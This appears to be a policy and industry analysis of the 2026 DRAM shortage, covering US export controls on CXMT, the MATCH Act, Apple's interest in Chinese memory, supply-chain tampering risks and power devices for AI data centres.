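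Tom's Hardware describes the Korean plants as "frozen in time". A freeze reduces supply less than a closure would, but the lost output grows each year as other factories move to finer processes. If such a move gives 25% more bits per wafer and Wuxi has to skip it, the world loses about 2% of its DRAM supply. Most of that loss would come after 2026, because the annual licences are new and an upgrade takes many months.

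The limits may also have prevented two factories from being built in the United States. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American flash subsidiary, had planned to spend $45 billion on two plants in New York State and to raise part of the money by expanding in Dalian. It dropped the plan when Washington delayed approval for the Dalian equipment, according to a Reuters report that 권 summarises. Solidigm says it is considering several options and hasn't chosen one. The plants would have made flash, so cancelling them does not affect the current DRAM shortage.

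### How much more could CXMT have built?

Despite the controls, Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to add more capacity in 2026 than any rival. They expect its capacity to grow by 85,000 wafers a month, from about 265,000 at the end of 2025 to 350,000 at the end of 2026, compared with increases of 60,000 for SK Hynix, 30,000 for Micron and 15,000 for Samsung. CXMT would then account for 45% of the four companies' new capacity.

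CXMT is building a site in Shanghai two to three times the size of its Hefei headquarters, with volume production due in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Wang and colleagues forecast 420,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 500,000 at the end of 2028. Chen cites the same 2028 figure from Morgan Stanley.

To estimate what the controls have cost, imagine that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had imposed no equipment restrictions on memory makers from October 2022 onwards. The estimate needs six assumptions:

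- **Lithography.** CXMT still cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind, because the Dutch government was already withholding them.
- **Actual output.** CXMT makes 10% of the world's DRAM bits in 2026. Wang and colleagues give it 9% in 2025 and 12% in 2027. Its 9% share of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 fits, since its prices are a little below its rivals'.
- **Wafers.** CXMT's average capacity in 2026 is 307,000 wafers a month, halfway between the two year-end figures. Without controls, its expansion would be between zero and twelve months ahead of the actual schedule.
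- **Bits per wafer.** Rivals get about 50% more bits from each wafer. This follows from the forecast for 2027, in which CXMT has 17% of capacity but only 12% of bits. Without controls, CXMT would have closed between a tenth of this gap and all of it.
- **Buyers.** CXMT can sell everything it makes.
- **Shortfall.** World supply in 2026 is 8% below demand, in line with the "high-single-digit" shortfall that Wang and colleagues expect. Closing it would take 8.7% more output (8 ÷ 92).

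| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start in building | none | 6 months (about 43,000 wafers a month) | 12 months (85,000 wafers a month) |
| Share of bits-per-wafer gap closed | one tenth | one third | all |
| CXMT's output compared with actual | 1.05 times | 1.33 times | 1.91 times |
| Extra supply, as share of world output | 0.5% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Share of the 2026 shortfall covered | 6% | 38% | all |

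The high case is hard to believe because CXMT would have to match the average of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron without EUV machines, only ten years after its founding. Part of the gap comes from inexperience, which imported machines would not have fixed. CXMT claims that its fifth-generation process, already in mass production, yields at least 50% more chips per wafer than the fourth. If that is true, the controls have slowed its progress but not stopped it.

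A lack of money would have limited how much CXMT could gain from a head start. Its gross margin was −113% in 2023, so it spent more than two yuan on production for every yuan of sales, and the margin was still slightly negative in 2024. Its state investors tolerated such losses for nearly a decade and might have paid for faster building. But the extra memory would have reached the market during or just after the 2023 glut. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would probably have responded by cutting investment further, which would have offset some of the supply CXMT added.

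The controls may even have increased some of China's spending. Rhodium Group argues that they sped up Beijing's campaign for self-sufficiency and prompted stockpiling of foreign tools. If so, CXMT's wafer capacity might have been no larger without the controls, and the low case would be more accurate.

CXMT's yields and costs are evidence of a larger effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the share of its dies that work is below the 85% to 90% normal for a mature process of that generation, and they name equipment limits as one possible reason. CXMT's DDR5 also costs over 30% more per bit to make than its rivals'. Better inspection and etching machines would have narrowed both gaps, but it is impossible to say by how much.

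CXMT had enough demand to sell more memory in 2026. Its Hefei and Beijing plants were running at full capacity, and Alibaba, which owns nearly 4% of the company, is one of its largest customers. Even if all the extra memory had stayed in China, it would have replaced imports and left more Korean and American DRAM for buyers elsewhere.

In the middle case, memory supply would have been 3.3% higher without the controls. If demand has an elasticity of −0.2, that would have reduced the price by about 15%. The DDR5 chip that cost $48 in September 2026 would have cost about $41, still nearly five times its price in October 2025. The controls therefore probably made the shortage worse, but they do not explain why it happened.

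YMTC adds little to this estimate because it has made flash rather than DRAM. It ranked third globally in flash shipments in the second quarter of 2026, with a 16.5% share, although it has been on the Entity List since 2022. About half of its third factory in Wuhan, due around 2027, is meant for DRAM. Without the controls, YMTC might have entered the DRAM market sooner, but probably not in time to matter in 2026.

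### How the shortage pays for CXMT's expansion

| Period | CXMT's revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.2 billion | −113% |
| 2024 | $3.3 billion | −4.7% |
| 2025 | $8.6 billion | 37.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $7.3 billion | over 70% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.8 billion | – |

Prices account for most of this growth. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped only 11% more bits than in the previous quarter, but its average price rose by about 57%. Third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, more than seven times that of a year earlier. If shipments grew by 40% over the year, the average rate Morgan Stanley expects, prices must have risen about fivefold. At year-earlier prices, the same shipments would have brought in about 24 billion yuan.

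Profit attributable to CXMT's shareholders was 54.4 billion yuan in that quarter, about $8 billion. That was more than four-fifths of the 66.6 billion yuan the company raised in Shanghai in July, in Asia's largest stock market listing of 2026. CXMT's factories earned more in total, because the 54.4 billion yuan excludes the share of profit belonging to outside investors, who hold over two-thirds of the economic interest in two of its manufacturing subsidiaries.

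CXMT's listing raised more than twice the 29.5 billion yuan it had said it needed. It had planned to spend about 70% of that 29.5 billion on production lines and better DRAM processes, and the rest on research. YMTC depends even less on outside money. It hopes to raise 33 billion yuan from its own listing, but made 33.4 billion in profit in the first quarter of 2026.

At 2026 memory prices, CXMT can afford Chinese machines in place of the ones that suppliers are barred from selling it, and extra wafers to make up for those that fail. Chen reports record orders at AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines. In late 2024, Rhodium Group judged AMEC and its larger rival Naura to be well behind the leading edge. But toolmakers improve by working with customers on production lines, and the memory boom has given Chinese toolmakers customers with plenty of money.

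The controls probably have not made CXMT richer. In the middle case, CXMT without controls would sell 33% more memory at a 15% lower price, and its revenue would be about 13% higher. Its rivals gain from the controls because they sell the same amount at a price about 18% higher than it would otherwise be. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) cites analysts who say the next round of controls could burden the Korean plants in China but help Samsung and SK Hynix keep their lead by slowing CXMT and YMTC.

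### The MATCH Act

That next round is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would push Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on April 2, 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.

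The April bill would ban selling anyone in China "chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines China cannot make itself. The ban would cover at least immersion lithography machines, which print finer circuits by shining deep ultraviolet light through water, and cryogenic etching machines, which work at very low temperatures. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, also lists restrictions like those of the Entity List on every factory run by CXMT, YMTC, SMIC, Huawei or the chipmaker Hua Hong. CXMT would then lose its more lenient treatment.

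Allied governments would have 150 days to show progress towards matching controls. After that, Washington would extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies' products, according to Office of Sen. Ricketts (2026).

By July, lawmakers were moving to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill for 2027. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The export controls gained support in December, after a Senate hearing on Nvidia's dealings with China. All three bills are in the final House text, published on December 8.

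The final text names immersion lithography and adds advanced machines for bonding dies, according to 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). The Commerce Department would have 150 days after enactment to issue the rules. Bonding machines matter for HBM, and Wang and colleagues thought CXMT would find packaging easier than making the dies, partly because fewer controls applied to packaging equipment.

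The new countrywide equipment controls would exempt existing factories in China as long as they are still owned and run by a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent are outside the countries of concern. The plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian appear to qualify, although they would still need their annual licences. A new foreign-owned factory would not be exempt. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the equipment rules were weaker than in the original bill. As of December 9, the House had not voted on the bill, which also needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

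Supporters of the MATCH Act mainly want to close the gaps between allied controls. When an American company is barred from selling or servicing a machine but a Dutch or Japanese competitor is not, the American company loses business and China still gets the machine. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* adds that Chinese companies evade the current rules through subsidiaries and front companies. A statute would also last longer than a BIS rule because, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out, no president could undo it alone.

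The Dutch government objects to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may export. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the government called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Boero (2026) reports in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* that ASML also fears knock-on effects across the chip industry.

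*ASML en de Match Act* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament that the Trump administration might not carry out the MATCH Act even if Congress passed it. This is compatible with ChinaTalk's point, because a president cannot repeal a statute, but the Commerce Department writes the detailed rules and could be slow to enforce them.

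For memory buyers, the bill's effect depends on how much of CXMT's expansion it stops. If CXMT could add no capacity after 2026, the world would lose the 70,000 wafers a month it plans to add in 2027 and the 80,000 in 2028. At CXMT's usual number of bits per wafer, that is about 2% of world DRAM output at the end of 2027 and 3.6% a year later. Wang and colleagues expect supply in 2027 to fall short of demand by a percentage in the low to mid teens, so the bill would make a large shortfall slightly larger.

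The actual loss would probably be smaller at first. If the president signed the bill at the end of December, the Commerce Department would have until about the end of May 2027 to write the rules. CXMT was due to start equipping its Shanghai site in late 2026, and it has the cash to buy early, as Chinese companies did before the HBM ban.

A ban on servicing could reduce supply faster because it would affect machines already in use. Lithography and etching machines need regular parts and adjustment, and Rhodium Group reports that US officials expected Chinese yields to fall sharply without foreign help. If CXMT lost a fifth of its output in 2027, world supply would fall by about 2.4%, and at a demand elasticity of −0.2 the price would rise by about 13%. Supporters of the bill count lower output at CXMT as a success, but phone and computer makers would pay part of the higher price for as long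 as the shortage lasted. The same loss would cost buyers little in a glut, so the controls would do less damage outside China if they took full effect after the new Korean and American factories opened.

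## Should buyers outside China use Chinese memory?

US law lets Apple, Dell and HP put CXMT's memory in consumer products, and in 2026 all three considered it. CXMT was already selling everything it made, so a purchase would have helped the buyer more than it eased the overall shortage. It would also have added little to CXMT's profits. The stronger objections to buying are that CXMT could undercut its rivals in the next glut, and that a tampered chip could end up in military equipment, where it could do the most damage.

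### What the law forbids and permits

Any American company can buy standard memory chips from CXMT or YMTC and negotiate the price, as Stanciuc explains in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (2026). The company needs a licence only to share product information, which either chipmaker would need to build a customised part.

| Measure | Companies covered | What it restricts | Effect on a phone maker |
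|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | YMTC, not CXMT | Exports to the company | Can still buy |
| 1260H list | Both | Pentagon purchases, including indirect ones from June 2027 | Can still buy for other customers |
| Section 5949 | Both, and SMIC | Federal purchases from December 23, 2027 | Can still buy for other customers |

Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act is the procurement ban that will affect the most products. It applies to nearly all electronics that federal agencies buy, from power chargers to fighter jets, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Regulators missed a December 2025 deadline for the final rule, then published a proposal in the Federal Register (2026) on February 17. Under the proposal, agencies could keep equipment they bought before the ban starts and keep buying spare parts for it. The public had until April 20 to comment, according to LexBlog.

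Contractors will have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether their products contain the banned chips, according to another law firm, Reed Smith. A computer maker that sells the same laptop to schools and federal agencies would therefore need either two parts lists or one without Chinese memory. That alone could deter a company with many government customers from buying it.

### A day off the Pentagon's list

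CXMT and YMTC briefly came off the 1260H list in February 2026. The Pentagon published the notice removing CXMT and withdrew it the same day, according to *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The piece describes the June update as a relisting, but *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), a Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews, describes the Trump administration as keeping CXMT on the list. The Reuters description is probably more accurate, since the Pentagon withdrew the removal so quickly.

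CXMT argues in its lawsuit that the designation is arbitrary and unsupported by evidence. The company says it sells chips for civilian use that follow the standard industry specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. A standard chip can also go into a military computer, so this argument does little to show that the designation is wrong. A ruling from August 2026 may help CXMT more. A federal appeals court partly overturned a Pentagon win against a drone-maker on the same list because the Pentagon had given no public rationale for its decision, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*.

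Even if CXMT wins in court, the Pentagon might only have to explain its decision better. Section 5949 would still apply, because Congress named CXMT in the statute.

Buyers also have to consider that BIS might add CXMT to the Entity List. The US government has held off listing CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, according to AppleMagazine, citing Reuters. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) says that officials took CXMT off a draft list in 2024, and that the company has since been through the review that comes before a listing. If so, BIS could list it at short notice. Akhter, a Microsoft lawyer writing in a personal capacity, wants BIS to list CXMT.

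### What Apple and the PC makers wanted

Apple buys most of its DRAM from Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. In June 2026 it raised MacBook and iPad prices and blamed "unsustainable" memory prices, according to *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that Apple was seeking US approval to buy from CXMT (Constantin, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*, 2026).

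According to Stanciuc, Apple wanted an assurance that CXMT would stay off the Entity List. Apple did not need approval to buy standard chips, and a listing would not stop it from buying them, but a listing could cut CXMT off from the tools and parts it needs to deliver. Apple had also considered YMTC's flash memory for the iPhone in 2022, but dropped the idea after pressure from Congress.

Apple was testing devices with CXMT's DRAM by early July, according to *Apple reportedly testing RAM chips from US-blocked Chinese company* (Moon, 2026). By August, the tests included iPhones and MacBooks, and Apple was asking the White House to approve CXMT memory for devices sold in China, according to *Apple Tests CXMT Memory for iPhones and MacBooks Amid Supply Crunch* (iClarified, 2026).

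Micron lobbied against the plan. In *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle*, Hess (2026) points out that President Trump had promised both cheaper goods and more domestic chip production, and that the dispute put those goals in conflict. Members of Congress from both parties sided with Micron. Representatives John Moolenaar and George Whitesides asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to stop American companies from buying from listed Chinese chipmakers and to put CXMT on the Entity List, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China* (2026). In a July 29 letter from Senator Schumer's office (2026), seven senators urged Apple to drop the plan.

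Lutnick said on August 14 that the administration was "not in favor" of the purchase and that he had told Apple so. Ten days later, a rumour spread that Trump would allow it for products sold in China once President Xi had visited in September. Evans (2026), in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory*, traces the rumour largely to a single social media post, and AppleInsider, in *Trump may use Apple Chinese RAM buy request as diplomatic tool* (2026), doubts that it had any basis.

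Reports conflict on whether PC makers already use CXMT's memory. In June, Liu (2026) reported in *Chinese memory brands ditch Samsung and Micron for homegrown CXMT and YMTC* that Dell, HP and the module maker Corsair were already adopting it, but in August Akhter described Dell and HP as evaluating it. Both accounts could be true if the companies used the chips in a few models while testing them for others. Another module brand, Patriot, denied using CXMT's chips after Tom's Hardware named it as a customer.

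### Does a purchase add supply or move it?

ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* argues for buying. It gives a "naive" estimate that full access to CXMT could add over 25% to the supply of conventional DRAM. The estimate compares the 240,000 wafers a month that CXMT uses for conventional DRAM with 957,000 at Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together. But the world already uses the chips from CXMT's wafers, so access would increase the supply available to American buyers without increasing the world's supply.

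Chinese customers such as Xiaomi and Lenovo had also booked CXMT's whole output, some under long-term contracts. In *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full*, Yang (2026) doubted that Apple could get the memory it wanted even with political approval. Zafar (2026) wrote in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse* that CXMT would supply Chinese phone makers first. In *Chinese makers of DRAM modules, SSDs have a serious advantage*, Shilov (2026) reported that an executive at Silicon Motion, which designs controllers for storage drives, said state guidance secures memory for Chinese firms.

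The think tank MERICS is more optimistic, and expects CXMT and YMTC to gain market share in Europe through low prices and available stock. This may be true of flash or small orders, but it is hard to reconcile with CXMT's factories running at full capacity.

If Apple outbid Xiaomi for 100 million gigabytes of CXMT's memory, the total supply of memory would not change. Apple would need 100 million gigabytes less from Samsung, and the argument for using Chinese memory in iPhones sold in China is that this leaves other makers' memory for AI servers or for iPhones sold elsewhere. But Xiaomi would still need memory and would bid for what Apple had left. The buyers who ended up with less would be those least able to pay, probably makers of cheap phones. This would happen even if Apple used the Chinese chips only in products sold in China.

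Buying Chinese memory frees up memory for AI only if some other customer goes without. ChinaTalk argues that Washington would benefit if that customer were Chinese. It reports that SMIC has already lost orders because phone and device makers won't buy processors without memory to go with them. Beijing could easily keep Chinese customers from losing their memory supply by telling CXMT whom to supply.

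Buying from CXMT could add supply over several years if a long contract persuaded the company to build more. But in 2026, CXMT's growth was probably limited more by equipment than by money or customers, and an order from Apple would not change that.

### Would it lower prices?

ChinaTalk estimates that using CXMT's memory could reduce the coming price increases by 5% to 15%, partly by putting more memory on the market. If demand has an elasticity of −0.2, lowering the price by 5% takes about 1% more supply, and lowering it by 15% takes about 3.3% more. CXMT makes about a tenth of the world's DRAM, so it would have to raise its output by 10% to 33%, which it could not do quickly with its factories full.

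ChinaTalk puts more weight on bargaining power. Once Apple has tested and approved CXMT's chips, it can threaten to leave Samsung, and Samsung may offer a lower price or a fixed-price contract to keep Apple's business. The threat works best when Samsung would struggle to find another customer. It was weak in 2026 because cloud companies were ready to take almost any memory that phone makers gave up.

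CXMT's prices offered little relief either. The senators cite an analysis that CXMT sometimes charged more than its foreign rivals and had recently raised prices for existing customers. Evans notes reports that Chinese suppliers had conceded little on price. A better reason for Apple to approve CXMT in 2026 was to have a backup supplier ready. Testing a new memory supplier takes months, and a company that has already done it can order as soon as chips become available.

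### How much would the money help CXMT?

Moolenaar and Whitesides argue that every purchase would subsidise the Chinese military's development of memory technology. CXMT denies any military ties. The senators point out that state shareholders owned over 35% of CXMT before its stock market listing, which is evidence of state backing but not of military work.

An Apple order would add little to CXMT's revenue, because CXMT would otherwise sell the same memory to other customers. Suppose Apple bought 12 gigabytes for each of 50 million iPhones, or 4.8 billion gigabits. At $1.90 a gigabit, that would cost about $9 billion, roughly an eighth of CXMT's annual sales at its third-quarter rate. If Apple paid 5% more than other customers, CXMT would gain about $450 million, compared with the roughly $8 billion it earned for its shareholders in the third quarter alone.

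The same reasoning weakens one of ChinaTalk's arguments for buying, that foreign orders might lead CXMT to make more conventional DRAM and less HBM. ChinaTalk suggests that CXMT might give HBM 15% of its capacity instead of 20%, because HBM is more profitable only when at least about 60% of stacks work. But the shortage already gives CXMT an incentive to favor conventional DRAM, even without an order from Apple.

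Apple's approval would probably be worth more to CXMT than Apple's money. Akhter quotes analysts at Citi, who described Apple's interest as "a strong validation of CXMT's product reliability". Other buyers would take CXMT more seriously, even after the shortage ends.

Apple's engineers might also help CXMT improve its chips, as they do with other suppliers. The licence requirement gives BIS a way to limit this, because CXMT would need Apple's product information to make a customised part. But Apple may not need a customised part, since its chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said there "isn't a lot of customization" in its memory.

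### Would the other makers withdraw?

Critics expect the greatest harm after the shortage. In a glut, DRAM prices can fall below cost, and a company with state support can keep producing while its rivals close factories. Buyers would then depend on the survivor. Akhter notes that ten companies shared about 80% of the DRAM market in 1995 and that three now hold more than 90%. Hitachi, IBM, Texas Instruments and others left the market. Germany's Qimonda collapsed despite several bailouts, and Japan's Elpida failed less than three years after receiving ¥30 billion in public money.

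These cases show that a glut can permanently remove suppliers, but they are poor evidence that a subsidised newcomer drives them out. CXMT did not exist at the time, and Qimonda and Elpida both failed despite government support. The history of SK Hynix is closer to what critics fear. Creditors, some of them state-owned, rescued the company (then called Hynix) in the early 2000s. In 2003 the United States and the European Union decided that the rescue was a subsidy and put duties of more than 30% on its chips. Hynix survived and is now one of the three leading makers.

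Moolenaar and Whitesides cite solar panels, steel, telecoms equipment and electric vehicles as industries where subsidized Chinese companies undercut foreign rivals. Flat screens resemble memory more closely, because their factories are also very expensive and their prices also swing. State-backed Chinese makers of liquid-crystal displays expanded through several slumps, and Samsung stopped making the displays in 2022.

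ChinaTalk expects memory to turn out differently, with foreign buyers losing interest in CXMT by 2028, once new factories open elsewhere. Export controls keep CXMT from getting the best machines, and it was at least three generations behind the leaders. The three leaders also have a reason to keep making conventional DRAM, because practice on standard dies improves the yield of the dies they later use in HBM.

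That prediction is doubtful if the new factories cause a glut. Buyers of cheap laptops and televisions care mostly about price, and CXMT could afford to cut its prices. If DRAM fell to 25 cents a gigabit, just covering its rivals' costs, and CXMT's costs were 30% higher, it would lose 7.5 cents a gigabit. It would lose about $2.8 billion a year at its third-quarter rate of output, roughly 37 billion gigabits a year. One quarter of 2026 profits would cover nearly three years of such losses, even without help from Beijing.

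The shortage has therefore given CXMT the means to survive a price war, whether or not Apple buys from it. Apple's approval would instead help CXMT find customers abroad when its home market was full.

Micron has the most to lose if buyers outside China use Chinese memory. It is the only DRAM maker headquartered in the United States, and it has committed about $200 billion to production there. Its new plants will open around the time many forecasters expect prices to fall. It also profits from the shortage that makes Apple look for other suppliers, and its shares fell on the August rumour. Akhter, who takes Micron's side, acknowledges that the leading makers fixed prices in the 2000s and that their reluctance to build contributed to the present shortage.

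Duties on subsidised chips during a glut would protect Micron more directly than a ban on buying them during a shortage. ChinaTalk suggests tariffs, or a cap on the share of a company's memory that can come from CXMT. Akhter prefers expanding allied supply through investment incentives, faster permits and long-term purchase commitments. The extra supply would help in the next shortage, but new factories can't be built in time to relieve this one.

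The senators doubt that Apple would use CXMT's chips only in products sold in China, because once Apple had approved a chip, it could easily use that chip worldwide. But section 5949 gives Apple a reason to keep the chips out of at least the devices it sells to the US government. MERICS advises European companies to stockpile memory instead of switching whole product lines to Chinese suppliers. A company that buys a small share of its memory from CXMT and keeps its other suppliers could stop buying from CXMT at little cost, because standard DDR5 chips from different makers are largely interchangeable.

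### What could a memory chip do to its user?

To steal a password, a tampered DRAM chip would have to recognise it and get it out of the machine. Recognising it would be hard, because processors usually scramble data before storing it, and some encrypt it. A PC module also spreads each piece of data over several chips, so no single chip holds all of it. And because a DRAM chip has no network connection, it would need a malicious program on the same computer to send the password anywhere.

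Changing data is easier than stealing it. In 2015, Google researchers took control of a laptop by reading some rows of its DRAM so rapidly that bits flipped in neighbouring rows, an attack called Rowhammer. The laptop's memory chips were ordinary. A chipmaker could design a chip to flip chosen bits whenever it received an unusual sequence of reads. An attacker would still have to run a program on the machine to send the sequence, but that program could then gain far more control than the operating system allows it.

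A chip could also be designed to stop working after a set time. The processor sends DRAM regular commands to refresh its contents, so a hidden circuit could count those commands and eventually disable the chip. DRAM loses its data when the power goes off, but a designer could preserve the count using tiny fuses similar to those DRAM chips already contain for permanent repairs. Encryption would not prevent this kind of sabotage.

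The risk of a hidden circuit in a mass-market phone's memory is small. A factory prints every die of a given design from the same masks, so a hidden circuit would normally appear in millions of chips. Analysis firms regularly take such chips apart, and a single discovery could destroy CXMT's export business. There is no well-documented case of a DRAM maker hiding a circuit in its chips. An attacker would do better to tamper with a small batch for a known customer, such as a weapons maker.

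Finished storage drives are riskier than DRAM because they contain a controller that runs its own software and could copy or alter files. A bare flash chip has no controller, and iPhones encrypt data before writing it to flash.

The senators also asked Apple what specifications it had shared with CXMT and whether CXMT's staff would enter its facilities. Someone who wanted Apple's secrets would probably learn more from these ordinary business contacts than from a memory chip.

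### Military demand for ordinary memory

Military radar, radios and aircraft computers need conventional DRAM. Because this equipment stays in service for decades, much of it uses older types, which the large makers have been retiring. The armed forces buy little memory compared with phone makers or cloud companies, and US law already lets the government put defence orders ahead of commercial ones at American suppliers. Using that priority would supply a radar maker more reliably than the route some supporters of buying from CXMT suggest, in which companies such as Apple buy Chinese memory and so free American and Korean memory for defence. Micron's domestic expansion also includes production for defence and aerospace.

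If consumer goods used more Chinese memory, it would be harder to keep that memory out of military equipment. A defence contractor might buy a standard computer board whose supplier had bought memory modules from a distributor, and the module brand might have changed chipmakers between batches. Most memory modules store a code that identifies the maker of their DRAM, and a technician can read it with free software. But a dishonest seller can rewrite the code, so for critical equipment the contractor would have to open samples and inspect the chips.

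The military has good reason to pay for those checks. A failed memory chip in a laptop means a repair, but in a missile or an aircraft the failure could kill people, and an adversary would gain much more from causing it.

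## Why are power devices short, and how far does AI hardware depend on them?

AI servers need power devices to supply electricity to their processors, and in 2026 suppliers were rationing some of these as well as memory. On May 6, Infineon (2026) told investors that its AI business was "on allocation", meaning it decided how much each customer would get. This shortage is milder than the memory shortage because makers had spare capacity to convert and AI companies could outbid most other buyers.

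### From the grid to the processor

Electricity usually reaches a data centre at 10,000 volts or more. Five steps bring it down to the one volt or less that a processor uses.

| Step | Typical voltages | Main power devices |
|---|---|---|
| Site transformer | 10,000 or more to 400–480, AC | None (copper and iron) |
| Backup system | 400–480 AC to DC and back to AC | IGBTs, some silicon carbide |
| Power supply unit | AC to 54 DC | Diodes and transistors in silicon, silicon carbide or gallium nitride |
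| Intermediate bus converter | 54 to about 12, DC | Silicon MOSFETs, some gallium nitride |
| Power stages | 12 to under 1, DC | Low-voltage silicon MOSFETs |

The early conversion steps handle high voltages and the late ones handle very large currents, so no single type of device suits them all. In its August results statement, Infineon (2026) assigned silicon carbide to the high-voltage steps between grid and rack, gallium nitride to the compact converters in the middle, and silicon to the last step beside the processor.

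A power stage contains two MOSFETs and a circuit that drives them. One MOSFET connects a coil to the 12-volt supply, the other connects it to ground, and they take turns hundreds of thousands of times a second. The coil smooths the pulses into a steady voltage, which equals the supply voltage times the fraction of time the first MOSFET is on. Getting 0.8 volts from 12 requires that MOSFET to be on 6.7% of the time. With a 54-volt supply, it would be on only 1.5% of the time. Such short pulses are hard to control, so designers put an intermediate converter between the 54-volt supply and the power stage.

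If each power stage supplies 50 amperes, a 1,000-watt processor drawing 1,250 amperes needs 25 stages, and a rack with 72 such processors needs 1,800. Splitting the current among stages also saves energy. If each stage has a resistance of 0.001 ohms, it loses 2.5 watts at 50 amperes, or about 63 watts for all 25. A single stage with the same resistance would lose 1,563 watts at 1,250 amperes, more than the processor uses.

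The number of stages grows with the processor's power. An Infineon executive expects processors to reach 2,000 watts, then 4,000, and perhaps 10,000 in future (郑, 2026, *数据中心需求“三个月一变”，功率半导体成供配电核心*). At 0.8 volts, a 10,000-watt processor would need 250 stages of 50 amperes. Designers are also moving some stages underneath the processor to shorten the current's path, because at 1,250 amperes even a wiring resistance of 0.0001 ohms wastes 156 watts.

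### Why racks are moving to 800 volts

Until recently, a 100-kilowatt rack counted as powerful, but designers are now planning one-megawatt racks. At 54 volts, a one-megawatt rack draws about 18,500 amperes. If its copper bars carry two amperes per square millimetre, each needs a cross-section of about 93 square centimetres, or nearly 10 centimetres on each side. At 800 volts, the rack draws 1,250 amperes, and each bar needs only about 6 square centimetres. A single 1,000-watt processor running at 0.8 volts draws the same current.

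Delivering the same power takes 14.8 times as much current at 54 volts as at 800 volts. Heat loss rises with the square of the current, so the same conductor would lose about 220 times as much at 54 volts. A conductor with a resistance of ten millionths of an ohm would lose 3,430 watts at 54 volts and 16 watts at 800. In practice, designers give up part of this gain to save copper and space, so the actual energy saving is smaller.

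In 2025 Nvidia proposed 800-volt direct current for its next generation of data centres, which raises demand for silicon carbide. A transistor on an 800-volt line also has to withstand voltage spikes, so designers usually choose one rated for 1,200 volts. In a conventional silicon MOSFET, doubling the blocking voltage raises the resistance more than fivefold for the same area. Another silicon transistor, the IGBT, can block 1,200 volts with less resistance, but it switches slowly and wastes energy each time. Silicon carbide withstands about ten times as strong an electric field as silicon, so the layer that blocks the voltage can be much thinner, which keeps the resistance low.

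Gallium nitride transistors are useful where space is short because they allow smaller voltage converters. In an 800-volt rack, the converter that lowers the voltage has to sit close to the processors, on boards that are already full. Gallium nitride transistors lose little energy each time they switch, so they can switch more often. At twice the frequency, the converter's coil handles half as much energy per cycle and can be about half the size. Chen (2026) reports in *Infineon, Nvidia push gallium nitride power for 800-volt AI data centers* that Infineon and Nvidia are working on gallium nitride chips for this converter.

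Semiconductor Today's *Infineon collaborates with Megmeet on 800VDC AI data-center power architectures* reports that Megmeet, a Chinese power-supply maker, used Infineon's silicon MOSFETs in its earlier single-phase server supplies and is using silicon carbide in a new three-phase power shelf. On Infineon's roadmap, supplies of up to 18 kilowatts can mix silicon with silicon carbide and gallium nitride, while a 30-kilowatt supply needs the latter two.

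Solid-state transformers could add to demand for power devices. They convert the grid's voltage with fast-switching power devices and a small transformer instead of a large one made of copper and iron. Several cloud companies have begun trials, according to 郑. A shortage of conventional transformers makes solid-state ones more attractive. At the start of 2026, the average wait between ordering a power transformer and receiving it was 128 weeks, according to *Chip industry update, Q2 2026* (James, 2026).

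In May Infineon estimated that AI data centres use $100 to $250 of power chips per kilowatt, with an average of about $175. A one-megawatt rack would therefore contain about $175,000 of these chips, a very small part of its total cost. Infineon expects better efficiency to lower the value per kilowatt over time, and solid-state transformers and power modules under the processor to raise it.

### Lead times, prices and reservations in 2026

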